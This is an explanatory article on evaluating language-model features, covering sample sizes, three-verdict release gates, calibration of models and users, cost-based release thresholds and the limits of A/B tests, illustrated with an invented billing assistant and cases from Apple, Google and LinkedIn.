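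Reading more random replies is a slow way to improve on this. An 80% chance of distinguishing a serious failure rate of 0.8% from one of 0.4% requires grading about 5,800 replies from each version. Targeted cases need far fewer replies. Suppose every serious failure comes from the 10% of questions about refund or cancellation rules. The failure rate on these questions is then 8% for the candidate and 4% for the current version. About 550 replies to these questions from each version would be enough, and 200 of the candidate's would contain 16 serious failures on average.

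The saving depends on the team knowing where serious failures occur. An assistant can also state a false refund deadline when a customer only asked what a charge was for, and a test set of refund questions would miss that, so some randomly chosen replies are still worth grading.

Running a dangerous question repeatedly also helps, but it reveals little about questions the team hasn't thought of. Even on a question the team does test, if the assistant gives a false rule in 2% of its replies, five runs would miss the error about 90% of the time.

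### A release gate with three verdicts

Many software teams use a gate, an automatic check that a new version has to pass before release. An ordinary gate has two verdicts, so it has to treat weak evidence as either a pass or a fail. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, adds a third, using the Wilson interval and a minimum pass rate chosen by the team:

| Position of the 95% interval | Verdict | Action |
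|---|---|---|
| All of it is at or above the minimum | Pass | Release, if the tests cover enough of the system |
| All of it is below the minimum | Fail | Block |
| The minimum lies inside it | Not enough evidence | A person decides |

If the observed pass rate is 90%, the lower end of the interval is about 79% with 50 runs, 83% with 100 and just over 85% with 200. With a minimum of 85%, only the 200-run result passes. The billing candidate's interval is 87.4% to 95.0%, so it would pass with a minimum of 85%, but with a minimum of 90% the verdict would be "not enough evidence".

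This gate checks one version against a fixed standard. For regressions, Bhardwaj uses a separate rule. A version fails only if the drop is statistically significant and large enough to matter. It passes only if the test was large enough to have probably detected such a drop, so a small eval that finds nothing wrong doesn't count as a pass.

The billing team would need a separate limit for serious failures. If the limit were 0.5%, finding none in 200 replies would not be enough, because the true rate could still be 1.5%. The team would need about 600 random replies with no serious failure. The candidate would have less than a 1% chance of passing that test. The current version, whose true rate is within the limit, would have only a 9% chance. The third verdict is useful here because one or two serious failures in 600 replies don't prove that the rate is above the limit.

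Each additional check raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%, so AgentAssay applies a stricter threshold to each check when there are several.

It also tries to reduce the number of runs with a sequential test. After each run, the software compares how well the results so far fit an acceptable pass rate and an unacceptable one, and it stops when the evidence strongly favours either. The stopping thresholds account for these repeated checks. A team that kept adding runs until the score looked good would release too many bad versions.

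Bhardwaj's tests used 7,605 runs of five models on shopping, customer support and coding tasks, and cost $227. Sequential testing took 22 runs per check instead of 100, but that comparison only covered agents that passed every run. An agent with a pass rate close to the minimum would usually need more runs.

The paper also reports that pass-or-fail testing detected 0% of behavioural changes, while a method that compares features such as output length and the tools an agent uses detected 86%. Pass-or-fail testing detected none because the pass rate did not drop. A change in length or tool use may be harmless, so the 86% is not the share of regressions caught. Tests with deliberately introduced regressions would measure that share, but they were still in preparation.

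## Comparing measured quality with what users expect

A release gate compares a measured pass rate with a minimum, but an eval doesn't show what the minimum should be. The right minimum depends on how readily users believe the answers, what they go on to ask, and how much a wrong answer harms them. For example, the same refund error does far more harm to a customer who trusts every reply than to one who checks the policy page.

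"Calibration" can refer to any of three comparisons, and a feature may do well on one and badly on another:

| Comparison | Question | Possible mismatch for the invented billing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence with its accuracy | When the model gives its answers a 95% chance of being right, are 95% of them right? | The model gives refund answers 95%, but only 80% are right |
| Users' confidence with the model's accuracy | When users give answers a 95% chance of being right, are 95% of them right? | Customers trust replies about refunds as much as replies about changing a card, though more of them are wrong |
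| The release bar with the errors users will accept | Does the minimum reflect what wrong answers cost? | The team accepts 90% good answers, whatever is wrong with the other 10% |

### Working out a calibration error

Suppose customers read 100 of the invented assistant's replies and estimate the chance that each is right. They give 60 replies a 95% chance, and 48 of these are right. They give the other 40 a 70% chance, and 26 are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

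$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. Accuracy is 80% in the larger group and 65% in the smaller one, so the gaps are 15 and 5 points. The ECE is therefore 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points. The same formula works for a model's confidence in its own answers.

ECE doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low, and it depends on how the answers are grouped. If people were 90% confident in half of the answers and 50% confident in the other half, and 70% of each half were right, grouping the answers by confidence would give an ECE of 20 points. Putting them all in one group would give an ECE of zero, because the overconfidence and underconfidence would cancel.

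A low ECE also doesn't mean that people can spot wrong answers. If customers gave each of the 100 replies a 74% chance of being right, and 26 were wrong, their ECE would be zero, but they couldn't tell which 26. AUC measures this ability as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The customers in the earlier example get 0.59.

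The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The customers' score is 0.20, slightly worse than the 0.19 they would get by giving every reply a confidence of 74%.

### How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy

Developers can calculate a model's confidence from its token probabilities or prompt it for a figure. Many companies don't reveal the probabilities, so recent studies often use prompts. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models this way, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, but they answered 79% of questions correctly.

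The average hides a difference between hard and easy questions. The models were overconfident on logic questions from a law-school entrance exam, where they were right only 59% of the time. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

The researchers asked models to guess a person's age at death, given their sex and an age they had already reached. The models then stated the chance that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, which varied the difficulty without changing the subject. The researchers calculated the true chance from US life tables. On average, models were 34% confident that their guess was within one year, but the true chance was under 10%. Overall, models sold as reasoning models had an average confidence within a point of their average score, while the other models were overconfident by about 14 points.

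People show the same pattern. As the simplest explanation, Michael and colleagues suggest that confidence responds only partly to difficulty, so it falls more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder. A model's stated confidence may therefore be least reliable on the unusual refund cases where the billing team needs it most.

Calibration also depends on the format of the questions. *BAS* (2026) reports that large models had an ECE near zero on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without answer options, all 12 models tested had an ECE between 49 and 84 points. An earlier experiment in *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) helps to explain the difference. When GPT-4o was given four options for each SimpleQA question, its accuracy rose from 35% to 73% and its ECE fell from 45 points to 4. Much of the drop in ECE probably came from accuracy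 rising closer to the model's confidence. Billing customers don't supply a list of possible answers, so a good multiple-choice result is weak evidence of how well calibrated the assistant will be when it answers them.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A person with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for someone who guesses among four options and gives each guess a 25% chance.

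The researchers read this as poor calibration, but the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that always stated 60% confidence and was right 60% of the time would be perfectly calibrated but still score 0.24. The worst result, 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, is clearer evidence of poor calibration, because a perfectly calibrated model's expected score is at most 0.25.

Models also seem more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes asking models for their confidence in each of four options, only one of which could be right, so the four figures should have added up to 100%. Their sum averaged 135% to 243%, depending on the method, when the prompt attributed the answer to the user, and 198% to 315% when it attributed the answer to the model. A developer may therefore get a lower figure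 by presenting the answer as someone else's, though it will probably still be too high.

### What people believe after reading an answer

Users rarely see a model's confidence, so they judge a reply mainly by its wording. This creates a calibration gap, which is the difference between how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy and how well users' confidence does. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this gap in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, using 301 participants and three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini). Each participant read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers calculated the models' own confidence from token probabilities, which participants didn't see.

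Participants' expected calibration error (ECE) was much higher than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because participants overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence.

The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. People used to a more accurate chatbot would overestimate these models on such a set, and the size of the gap may be different in an ordinary product. This doesn't explain the low AUC as well, because people who expect too much of every answer can still rank some above others.

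In a second experiment the researchers varied how confident the explanations sounded and how long they were. People trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure", as they should. They also trusted longer explanations more, although length didn't help them spot errors. Their AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the model's stated confidence.

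To estimate what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses where it already did. Both the calibration gap and the difference in AUC shrank. This was a simulation, since no participant used an assistant that matched its wording to its confidence throughout. Matching also didn't make participants' final answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, probably because most participants had no other way to find the right option, whereas a billing customer who doubts a refund date can look up the policy.

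Newer research on explanations gives a mixed picture. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked participants to judge answers by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, to hard science and maths problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people, who saw eight problems each:

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
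|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes people accept answers, right or wrong. Their figures don't support this for the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers but did not change acceptance of wrong ones. Arguments for and against look most promising, but each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so a fall from 54% to 47% could easily be due to chance.

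Showing people a model's confidence can make them more overconfident if the figure is too high. In an experiment from *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered questions before and after seeing a language model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 69%, while their confidence in their own answers rose from 67% to 78%. In a group that also saw the model's confidence, accuracy rose from 62% to 70% and confidence from 69% to 85%. The billing team should therefore measure the model's calibration on the team's own questions before showing customers its confidence.

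### How good answers attract the wrong questions

People also use the answers they have seen to decide what else to ask. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalization function. They collected 18,972 examples. In each, a participant estimated the chance that a model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise the estimate.

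For most random pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates. When they did, the revisions were regular enough for BERT, a small language model, to predict fairly well. Its predictions suggest that people revise more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

These inferences can make a better model less successful in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn first. Someone who sees the second model solve multivariable problems will reasonably trust it with single-variable ones. As a result, the second model may get a smaller share of its users' questions right, even though it is at least as good as the first on every question.

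Invented figures for two billing assistants show the size of the effect. Version A answers 90% of billing questions correctly, and customers ask it nothing else. Version B answers 92% of billing questions correctly, and it is so fluent that customers start asking about tax, where it is right only 60% of the time. If tax makes up 30% of its questions, its overall success rate is

$$0.7 \times 92\% + 0.3 \times 60\% = 82.4\%.$$

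Version B does worse than version A once tax questions exceed about 6% of the total. An eval built from version A's traffic would contain no tax questions, so version B would score higher on it.

Whether customers are worse off depends on what they would have done otherwise. If they would have asked an accountant, the assistant has replaced a better source. If they would have guessed, an assistant that is right 60% of the time may help, as long as its mistakes do little harm. The team can add questions from neighbouring topics to the eval and check that the assistant declines those it can't answer reliably. Customers may start asking about new topics later, so this check is not a permanent safeguard.

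The evidence that this happens with real models is suggestive but weak. Vafa and colleagues used BERT's predictions of people's beliefs to compare eight models. For people who would use a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 was the best match, scoring 0.569 against 0.528 for the runner-up. For people who would insist on 99% confidence, GPT-4 was the worst match, but the scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. This is better evidence that GPT-4 lost its advantage than that it became worse than the other models. All eight models are also now old.

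People may also expect a model to be more like a person than it is. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked participants to predict what an AI would choose for a human user in economic problems. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. A person who explains invoices well often knows something about tax, so customers may assume the same of the assistant.

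### Setting the release bar by cost

Vafa and colleagues' framework includes a rule for deciding when to rely on an answer. If a wrong answer costs $\alpha$ times as much as a right one is worth, rely on the answer only when its chance of being right is at least

$$\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

Suppose a good answer from the invented billing assistant saves a customer 5 minutes compared with asking staff. An ordinary failure costs 5 minutes and a serious one 600, once the customer has discovered the mistake, argued about it and perhaps lost money. If ordinary failures were the only risk, $\alpha$ would be 1 and the bar 50%. If serious failures were the only risk, $\alpha$ would be 120 and the bar 99.2%. No single pass rate suits both, so the team should count each outcome at its own cost:

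| Minutes saved or lost per answer (invented) | Current version | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 90% × 5 = +4.50 | 92% × 5 = +4.60 |
| Ordinary failures | 9.6% × 5 = −0.48 | 7.2% × 5 = −0.36 |
| Serious failures | 0.4% × 600 = −2.40 | 0.8% × 600 = −4.80 |
| Total | +1.62 | −0.56 |

Over 100,000 answers a week, the current version saves customers 2,700 hours and the candidate costs them about 930.

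The team needs only a rough estimate of how many minutes a serious failure loses a customer. The candidate gains 0.22 minutes per answer from extra good answers and fewer ordinary failures, but it produces 0.4 percentage points more serious failures, so it is worse whenever a serious failure loses a customer more than 0.22 ÷ 0.004 = 55 minutes. Someone who thinks 600 minutes is far too high and estimates 100 should still reject the candidate. If the loss is above about 1,000 minutes, customers would be better off without the current version too.

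With the same costs, the candidate would match the current version if the team turned enough of its serious failures into ordinary ones to lower the serious failure rate from 0.8% to about 0.43%.

This calculation is weak because it adds up minutes across different people. It lets 120 customers who each save 5 minutes offset one who loses ten hours, but the customer who loses the time gets nothing in return and may reasonably object. This is another reason to keep the separate limit on serious failures, however much time the feature saves everyone else.

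### Four ways to close the gap

Improving quality only by making the wording clearer would leave the false refund rules in place and might make customers trust them more.

Another option is to show uncertainty or make answers easier to check. Palod and colleagues cite earlier research in which showing sources made people rely less on wrong answers. The billing assistant could link to the policy whenever it states a rule.

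The company could also narrow the feature by sending all questions about refund and cancellation rules to staff. The table below compares these two options, assuming as before that such questions make up 10% of traffic and cause every serious failure. With the link, customers spend an extra minute on each of these questions and catch half of the false rules, which turns those serious failures into ordinary ones. On all other questions, the current version gives 92% good answers and the candidate 94%. Asking staff counts as zero because savings are measured against it.

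| Minutes saved per question (invented) | Current version | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant answers everything | +1.62 | −0.56 |
| It links to the policy when it states a rule | +2.71 | +1.72 |
| Staff answer all questions about rules | +3.78 | +3.96 |

If staff answer the questions about rules, the candidate becomes the better version. This depends on recognising those questions. If more than about 8% of them reached the assistant, the current version would be better again. These figures leave out the cost of staff time.

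The fourth way is to hand over control in stages. At first the billing assistant drafts replies, and staff correct and send them. When its drafts on a topic are good enough, it answers questions on that topic without review, while staff keep approving replies about refunds. Later it might issue small refunds itself. From the staff's corrections, the team learns how often the assistant fails on real questions before any customer receives an unreviewed reply.

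The time that answers save or lose customers can also determine when to move to the next stage. Under the assumptions above, 74% of the candidate's answers to rule questions are good. At that rate, letting it answer these questions alone would save customers time only if fewer than about 0.4% of its answers stated a false rule, and currently 8% do. Even after a large improvement, staff would need to see about 750 drafts in a row with no false rule before the team could be 95% confident that the rate was low enough.

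Staff may start approving drafts without reading them properly. The team can check for this as it does with raters, by inserting drafts with known mistakes. Issuing refunds needs a separate eval, because an assistant that writes good drafts may still not issue refunds safely.

A company could instead let the model decide when to ask for help, but the model would then have to judge its own competence. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, call errors in that judgement metacognitive miscalibration. An overconfident model answers when it should look something up or defer to a person, and in a task with many steps, one such mistake can undermine all the later steps. Since models tend to be most overconfident on hard questions, a fixed rule that sends certain topics to staff seems safer.

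### Apple's news summaries

Apple used several of these remedies after its iPhone notification summaries produced false news alerts. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) reports that some users received a false alert, with the BBC's logo, that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murder, had shot himself. Another alert named the winner of a darts final before the match took place.

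People probably trusted these alerts because of the BBC's record, which was unrelated to the accuracy of Apple's model. The harm from an error also depended on the type of notification. Someone who gets a garbled summary of a friend's message will often notice the mistake from context, but a false report of a shooting looks like any other news.

Apple said in a statement quoted in Mediaite's *Apple Suspends AI News Alerts After False BBC Story* that summaries for the "news and entertainment category" would be temporarily unavailable. Silicon Republic reported that Apple also planned to put summaries in italics and let users turn them off for individual apps from the lock screen.

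News summaries returned in iOS 26, later in 2025. According to 9to5Mac, users see a red warning when they first turn them on, and each summarised news alert has a label. iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone* quotes a disclaimer that summarising "may change the meaning of the original headlines".

A general warning may bring users' average confidence closer to the summaries' accuracy, which could lower their ECE. But it can't help them tell a false alert from a true one, so it may not change their AUC.

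It is hard to say whether the summaries themselves have improved. 9to5Mac wrote that Apple hadn't been forthcoming about what had changed, and the available error figures don't measure news summaries. The Decoder reported on a test for social stereotypes by the research group AI Forensics, in which Apple's model made things up in 15% of scenarios, compared with 6% for a smaller Google model.

### Google's AI Overviews

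AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of Google's search results, have become more accurate but possibly harder to check. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprinted New York Times article, describes tests by the AI company Oumi on SimpleQA questions. The answers were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved to Gemini 3, a newer model. The article reports that the share of right answers whose linked pages didn't fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%.

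Oumi's own account, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), shows that this rise comes from only the 158 questions for which Oumi could compare both periods. The two percentages are shares of all answers to those questions, not just the right ones. A change that large is unlikely to be chance, but the sample is much smaller than the 4,326 searches mentioned in the article. In a larger sample of 1,609 answers from the later period, 39% were both right and fully supported.

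Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't reflect what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about three points on a corrected version, which answers only the first objection. SimpleQA's questions are meant to be difficult, so 9% is not the error rate for ordinary searches. The article's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour applies that rate to all of Google's searches, as if each one produced an AI Overview.

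The figures for support also depend on the questions and the method. Webb found that the cited sources did not support about a third of individual claims, though an unsupported claim may still be true. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that 11% of 98,020 claims from trending searches in March and April 2026 were unsupported. Oumi compared each answer only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, so it could count a claim as unsupported when the evidence was elsewhere on the page. It also used model judges, including one of its own, and sells tools for building such judges.

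Even so, if answers are more accurate but fewer links contain the evidence for them, users may find it harder to identify the wrong answers that remain. Google tells users in its fine print to double-check the answers, and the links are the easiest way to do so.

Warnings may not protect the company either. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) reports on a June 2026 ruling that may force Google to bear some of the cost of such errors.

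## Why an A/B test can miss rare and serious failures

The billing team had to guess how much time customers lose to each kind of failure. An A/B test depends less on guesses, because the team can compare what real customers do with each version.

### How random assignment isolates a change

Suppose the team gave the candidate version to everyone on a Monday, and customers gave fewer thumbs-down that week. The candidate might be better, or the week before might have included the monthly billing date, when customers are angrier. In an A/B test, software randomly assigns each customer to one of the two versions, usually half to each, and keeps them on it until the test ends. The two groups, called arms, go through the same billing dates, price rises and outages, so they differ only by chance and in the version they use. If their results differ by more than chance can easily explain, the version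 is the likely cause.

Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, call controlled experiments the gold standard for claims about causes, but show that even companies selling testing software misdescribe the results. The usual measure is the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two versions had the same effect, so a p-value of 0.05 doesn't mean the result has a 5% chance of being a fluke. Suppose one in ten of a team's changes is a real improvement, the rest do nothing, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement. Out of 1,000 changes, the tests would detect 80 of the 100 real improvements, but they would also pick out about 22 useless changes, because 2.5% of the other 900 would look significantly better by chance. About 22% of the apparent improvements would therefore be flukes.

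An A/B test can catch problems that nobody thought to put in a rubric. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that the company's teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments to prevent harm to secondary metrics, such as more crashes or shorter sessions, and that no eval had flagged those problems. If the billing candidate took eight seconds longer to reply, some customers would give up and phone instead, and an eval that graded only the text would miss this.

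### How many answers a test needs

Power is the chance that a test will detect an effect of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, give a simple rule:

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $n$ is the size of each arm, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the metric and $\delta$ is the smallest difference the team wants to detect. For a yes-or-no metric with rate $p$, such as whether a user clicks, the variance is $p(1-p)$. Halving $\delta$ quadruples the number of users needed.

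The researchers wrote the paper in response to a study of 919 website visits, which reported that rounded buttons raised the click rate by 55%. In their experience, changes to a website typically move a metric by less than 1%. At the study's click rate of 7.19%, a test would need about 516,000 users per arm to detect a 2% relative improvement. The researchers ran three replications, each with 1.9 to 2.9 million users. The estimated improvements were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and none was statistically significant.

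In one test, the Wikimedia Foundation changed a donation box from square to round corners and measured an effect of −15%. The staff found that implausible and asked an outside statistician, who noticed that a bug had unbalanced the test groups. Checking the sizes of the groups is an easy way to catch such bugs.

### Doubling the serious failures

The invented billing assistant has a thumbs-down button. Customers press it after 0.8% of good answers, 3% of ordinary failures and 10% of serious ones. Good answers get some thumbs-downs because some people dislike the refund policy, however well the assistant explains it. The table compares the current version, an otherwise identical version with twice as many serious failures, and the real candidate.

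| Thumbs-down per 100,000 answers (invented) | Current version | Only serious failures double | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After good answers | 720 | 717 | 736 |
| After ordinary failures | 288 | 288 | 216 |
| After serious failures | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 1,048 | 1,085 | 1,032 |

If only serious failures double, the thumbs-down rate rises from 1.048% to 1.085%, a change of 0.037 percentage points. Detecting that change takes about 1.22 million answers per arm, or 24 weeks of the assistant's entire traffic. Having people grade randomly chosen answers would take only about 5,850 per arm, as calculated earlier. The thumbs-down rate also includes complaints about other things, about 1,000 per 100,000 answers, which make the rise in serious failures hard to see.

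The real candidate also has fewer ordinary failures. That removes 72 thumbs-down per 100,000 answers, while the extra serious failures add 40 and the extra good answers add 16. The thumbs-down rate falls from 1.048% to 1.032%, so the candidate does better in the test despite having twice as many serious failures. In a two-week test, it would have the lower rate about 64% of the time and look significantly worse about 1% of the time. A longer test would be more likely to show the candidate with the lower rate, which would make the team more confident in the wrong choice.

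Even with more feedback, the candidate's rate would come out higher only if customers objected to more than 14% of serious failures. If they objected to every one, the test would still need about 20,600 answers per arm, over three times as many as direct grading.

Reading the complaints is more informative than only counting them. If someone read every reply that got a thumbs-down and counted the false refund and cancellation rules, they would compare 40 per 100,000 answers with 80. This comparison needs about 59,000 answers per arm, a little over a week of traffic, and requires reading roughly 600 complaints about each version.

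All these figures assume that answers are independent. But the test assigns customers, who may each receive several answers, and someone who dislikes chatbots may press the button every time. With four answers per customer and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the correction for similar cases given earlier raises the number of answers needed per arm from 1.22 million to about 1.59 million, which would take 32 weeks to collect. A team that assigns users but counts answers needs a method that accounts for this correlation, such as the delta method, which calculates the margin of error from each user's totals.

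### Harm to a small group

An average over all users can also hide harm to a few of them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. In a week-long test with a million users per arm, each arm would include about 700 people in the first group and 1,500 in the second. A new version could give these people much worse responses without noticeably changing the average rating. Because these conversations are so rare, OpenAI supplements its measurements of live use with offline evals on deliberately difficult conversations.

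Improvements can be just as hard to detect. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes short safety notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. In tests of high-risk situations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. In everyday chats, people had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes. OpenAI ran the second comparison to check that the notes did no damage. It was the right test for that purpose, but on its own it would have given no reason to release the notes.

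Analysing each group separately is difficult when a group is small, because it has little data. Suppose 1% of the invented company's customers pay yearly and have a different refund rule. A new version lowers their share of good answers by 10 percentage points, with ordinary failures in their place, and raises everyone else's share by 0.2 points. The overall share of good answers rises by about 0.1 points. To detect the harm using thumbs-down ratings, the team would need about 37,000 answers per arm from yearly customers, which would take 74 weeks to collect at their share of the traffic. Graders would need only about 200 of those answers per arm, but someone would first have to think of checking yearly customers.

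Some customers may not be in the test. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. One problem it lists is that short experiments include too many very active users and miss anyone who doesn't use the product during the test. A customer who contacts the billing assistant once a year has about a 4% chance of doing so during a two-week test.

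### Errors that users don't notice

The 10% thumbs-down rate for serious failures may be too high. A customer wrongly told that refunds are available for 30 days has no reason to object until the company refuses one. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of model-written feedback on statistics exams, separates errors that students can easily spot from those they probably can't. In a question about owning dogs or cats, the model invented birds and fishes, which would confuse a student but probably not mislead one. In eight other cases, its feedback confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order, with nominal ones, whose categories don't. The researchers expect convincing errors like these to do more lasting harm, but they did not measure what students learned.

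Ratings of a real product are consistent with this. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a model to classify more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. The share of thumbs-up ratings was above average in conversations where the text showed that a user had adopted a false belief because of the assistant. It was well below average where users had sent messages the assistant wrote for them, or relied on its value judgements, and there were signs that this had gone wrong. Users in those conversations often expressed regret, so they knew something had gone wrong. The evidence is limited because the sample includes only people who chose to give a rating, and each rating applies to a whole conversation.

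Ratings can favour worse answers, but the billing team's test would fail even if they didn't. If customers who are told a false rule press thumbs-down 0.8% of the time, the same rate as after a good answer, doubling the serious failures doesn't change the overall rate, and no amount of traffic would reveal the increase. The same applies to any other behaviour the team might measure during the test, such as asking again or phoning staff, if misled customers behave like satisfied ones.

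### Harm that appears after the test

Misled customers often find out eventually, but the test may have ended by then. Suppose the assistant tells a monthly subscriber that deleting the app cancels the plan. The customer discovers the mistake at the next charge, which may be up to a month away. If answers and charges are spread evenly over time, only about 23% of the customers misled during a two-week test will have been charged before it ends. For yearly subscribers, the figure is about 2%.

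*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) describes the general problem that companies have to decide before they can measure outcomes such as long-term retention, which may take 30, 60 or 90 days. Users also join a test gradually, so when the company decides, the outcome is known only for those who joined earliest. Companies therefore use early signals to predict the later result.

Early results usually hold up, which is the best argument against worrying too much about this. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the two-week decision would have matched the two-month decision 95% of the time. Most of the workshop's participants thought effects rarely change from good to bad, and suspected that published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make better stories.

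The exceptions are worrying for language-model features, because they include changes to the quality or relevance of content:

- When Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant, people put more effort into rewording their searches, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often.
- Facebook switched off some of its quality signals for a random group of users, including those against clickbait. After a month the group was more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts shown. After two years it was less active.

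A chatbot that answers badly could produce the first pattern, since customers who have to ask again use it more for a while.

The 95% figure is also less reassuring for rare failures than it looks. If a test misses a harm at both two weeks and two months, the two results count as agreeing. Companies usually end experiments with large effects early, so long-running ones are not a typical sample. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. For the billing team, running one would mean leaving half of its customers with the worse version for months.

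### More changes than a team can test

An A/B test uses up traffic, and prompts are easy to change, so a team may make more edits than it can test. To detect a relative change of 10% in the thumbs-down rate, the invented team needs about 151,000 answers per arm, which take three weeks to collect. At that rate it can run about 17 tests a year. If it edits its prompt three times a week, it can test roughly one edit in nine.

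Large platforms, with more than 10 million monthly users, run 10,000 to 100,000 experiments a year, and sometimes more. They can put the same person in several tests at once, which works well if one test changes a button and another changes the search results. Two edits to the same prompt are harder to test this way because the model processes them together, so the effect of one may depend on the other.

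Models are sensitive to phrasing, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect, yet teams will naturally skip the test for edits that look trivial, such as correcting a typo. Small regressions can also build up. Twenty edits that each raised the rate of serious failures by 0.02 percentage points would take the assistant from 0.4% to 0.8%, and even graders would need about 1.6 million answers per arm to detect a single increase. The total increase would be much easier to detect by comparing the latest version with the one from before the twenty edits.

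LinkedIn deals with the shortage of traffic by rejecting weak versions before the A/B test. Le and colleagues describe replaying real searches through candidate models, sometimes hundreds of them, and having the company's small judge model grade the results. This exposed one model's 16% drop in finding relevant results for searches involving companies before any user saw it. Choosing a candidate now takes three days instead of two weeks because nobody has to wait for users' clicks.

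### Grading the answers inside the test

LinkedIn also grades what users see, which can reveal problems that engagement metrics miss. In one incident, a fault in the live system raised the share of poor matches among the top ten search results by 40% in a week. The company's closest engagement metric for relevance, the ratio of jobs people dismissed to jobs they applied for, barely moved, possibly because people scrolled past the bad results. This happened during ordinary monitoring, but an A/B test that relied on the same ratio would have missed the problem too. It was only one incident, and engagement might have fallen later.

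The same paper contains the best reply to the case against A/B tests, which is to put a judge inside them. In two successive tests on LinkedIn's job alerts, the team measured both the judge's grades and users' behaviour:

| Change against the existing version | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Poor matches in the top ten | −28.9% | −50.9% |
| Good matches that reached the top ten | +10.1% | +16.5% |
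| Daily active users | +0.12% | +0.13% |

All of these changes were statistically significant. The judge's assessments could show that the results had improved, and the number of daily users could show that the improvement hadn't driven people away.

The two kinds of evidence are not equally strong. The new versions used a small model that LinkedIn had trained to imitate the judge, so the judge was bound to rate many of their choices highly. The growth in daily users doesn't depend on the judge's ratings, but it may not have come from better matches. Le and colleagues say that finding more good jobs let LinkedIn send more alerts, and more alerts would probably bring people back even if the average match were no better. A test that held the number of alerts fixed would separate the effect of better matches from the effect of more alerts.

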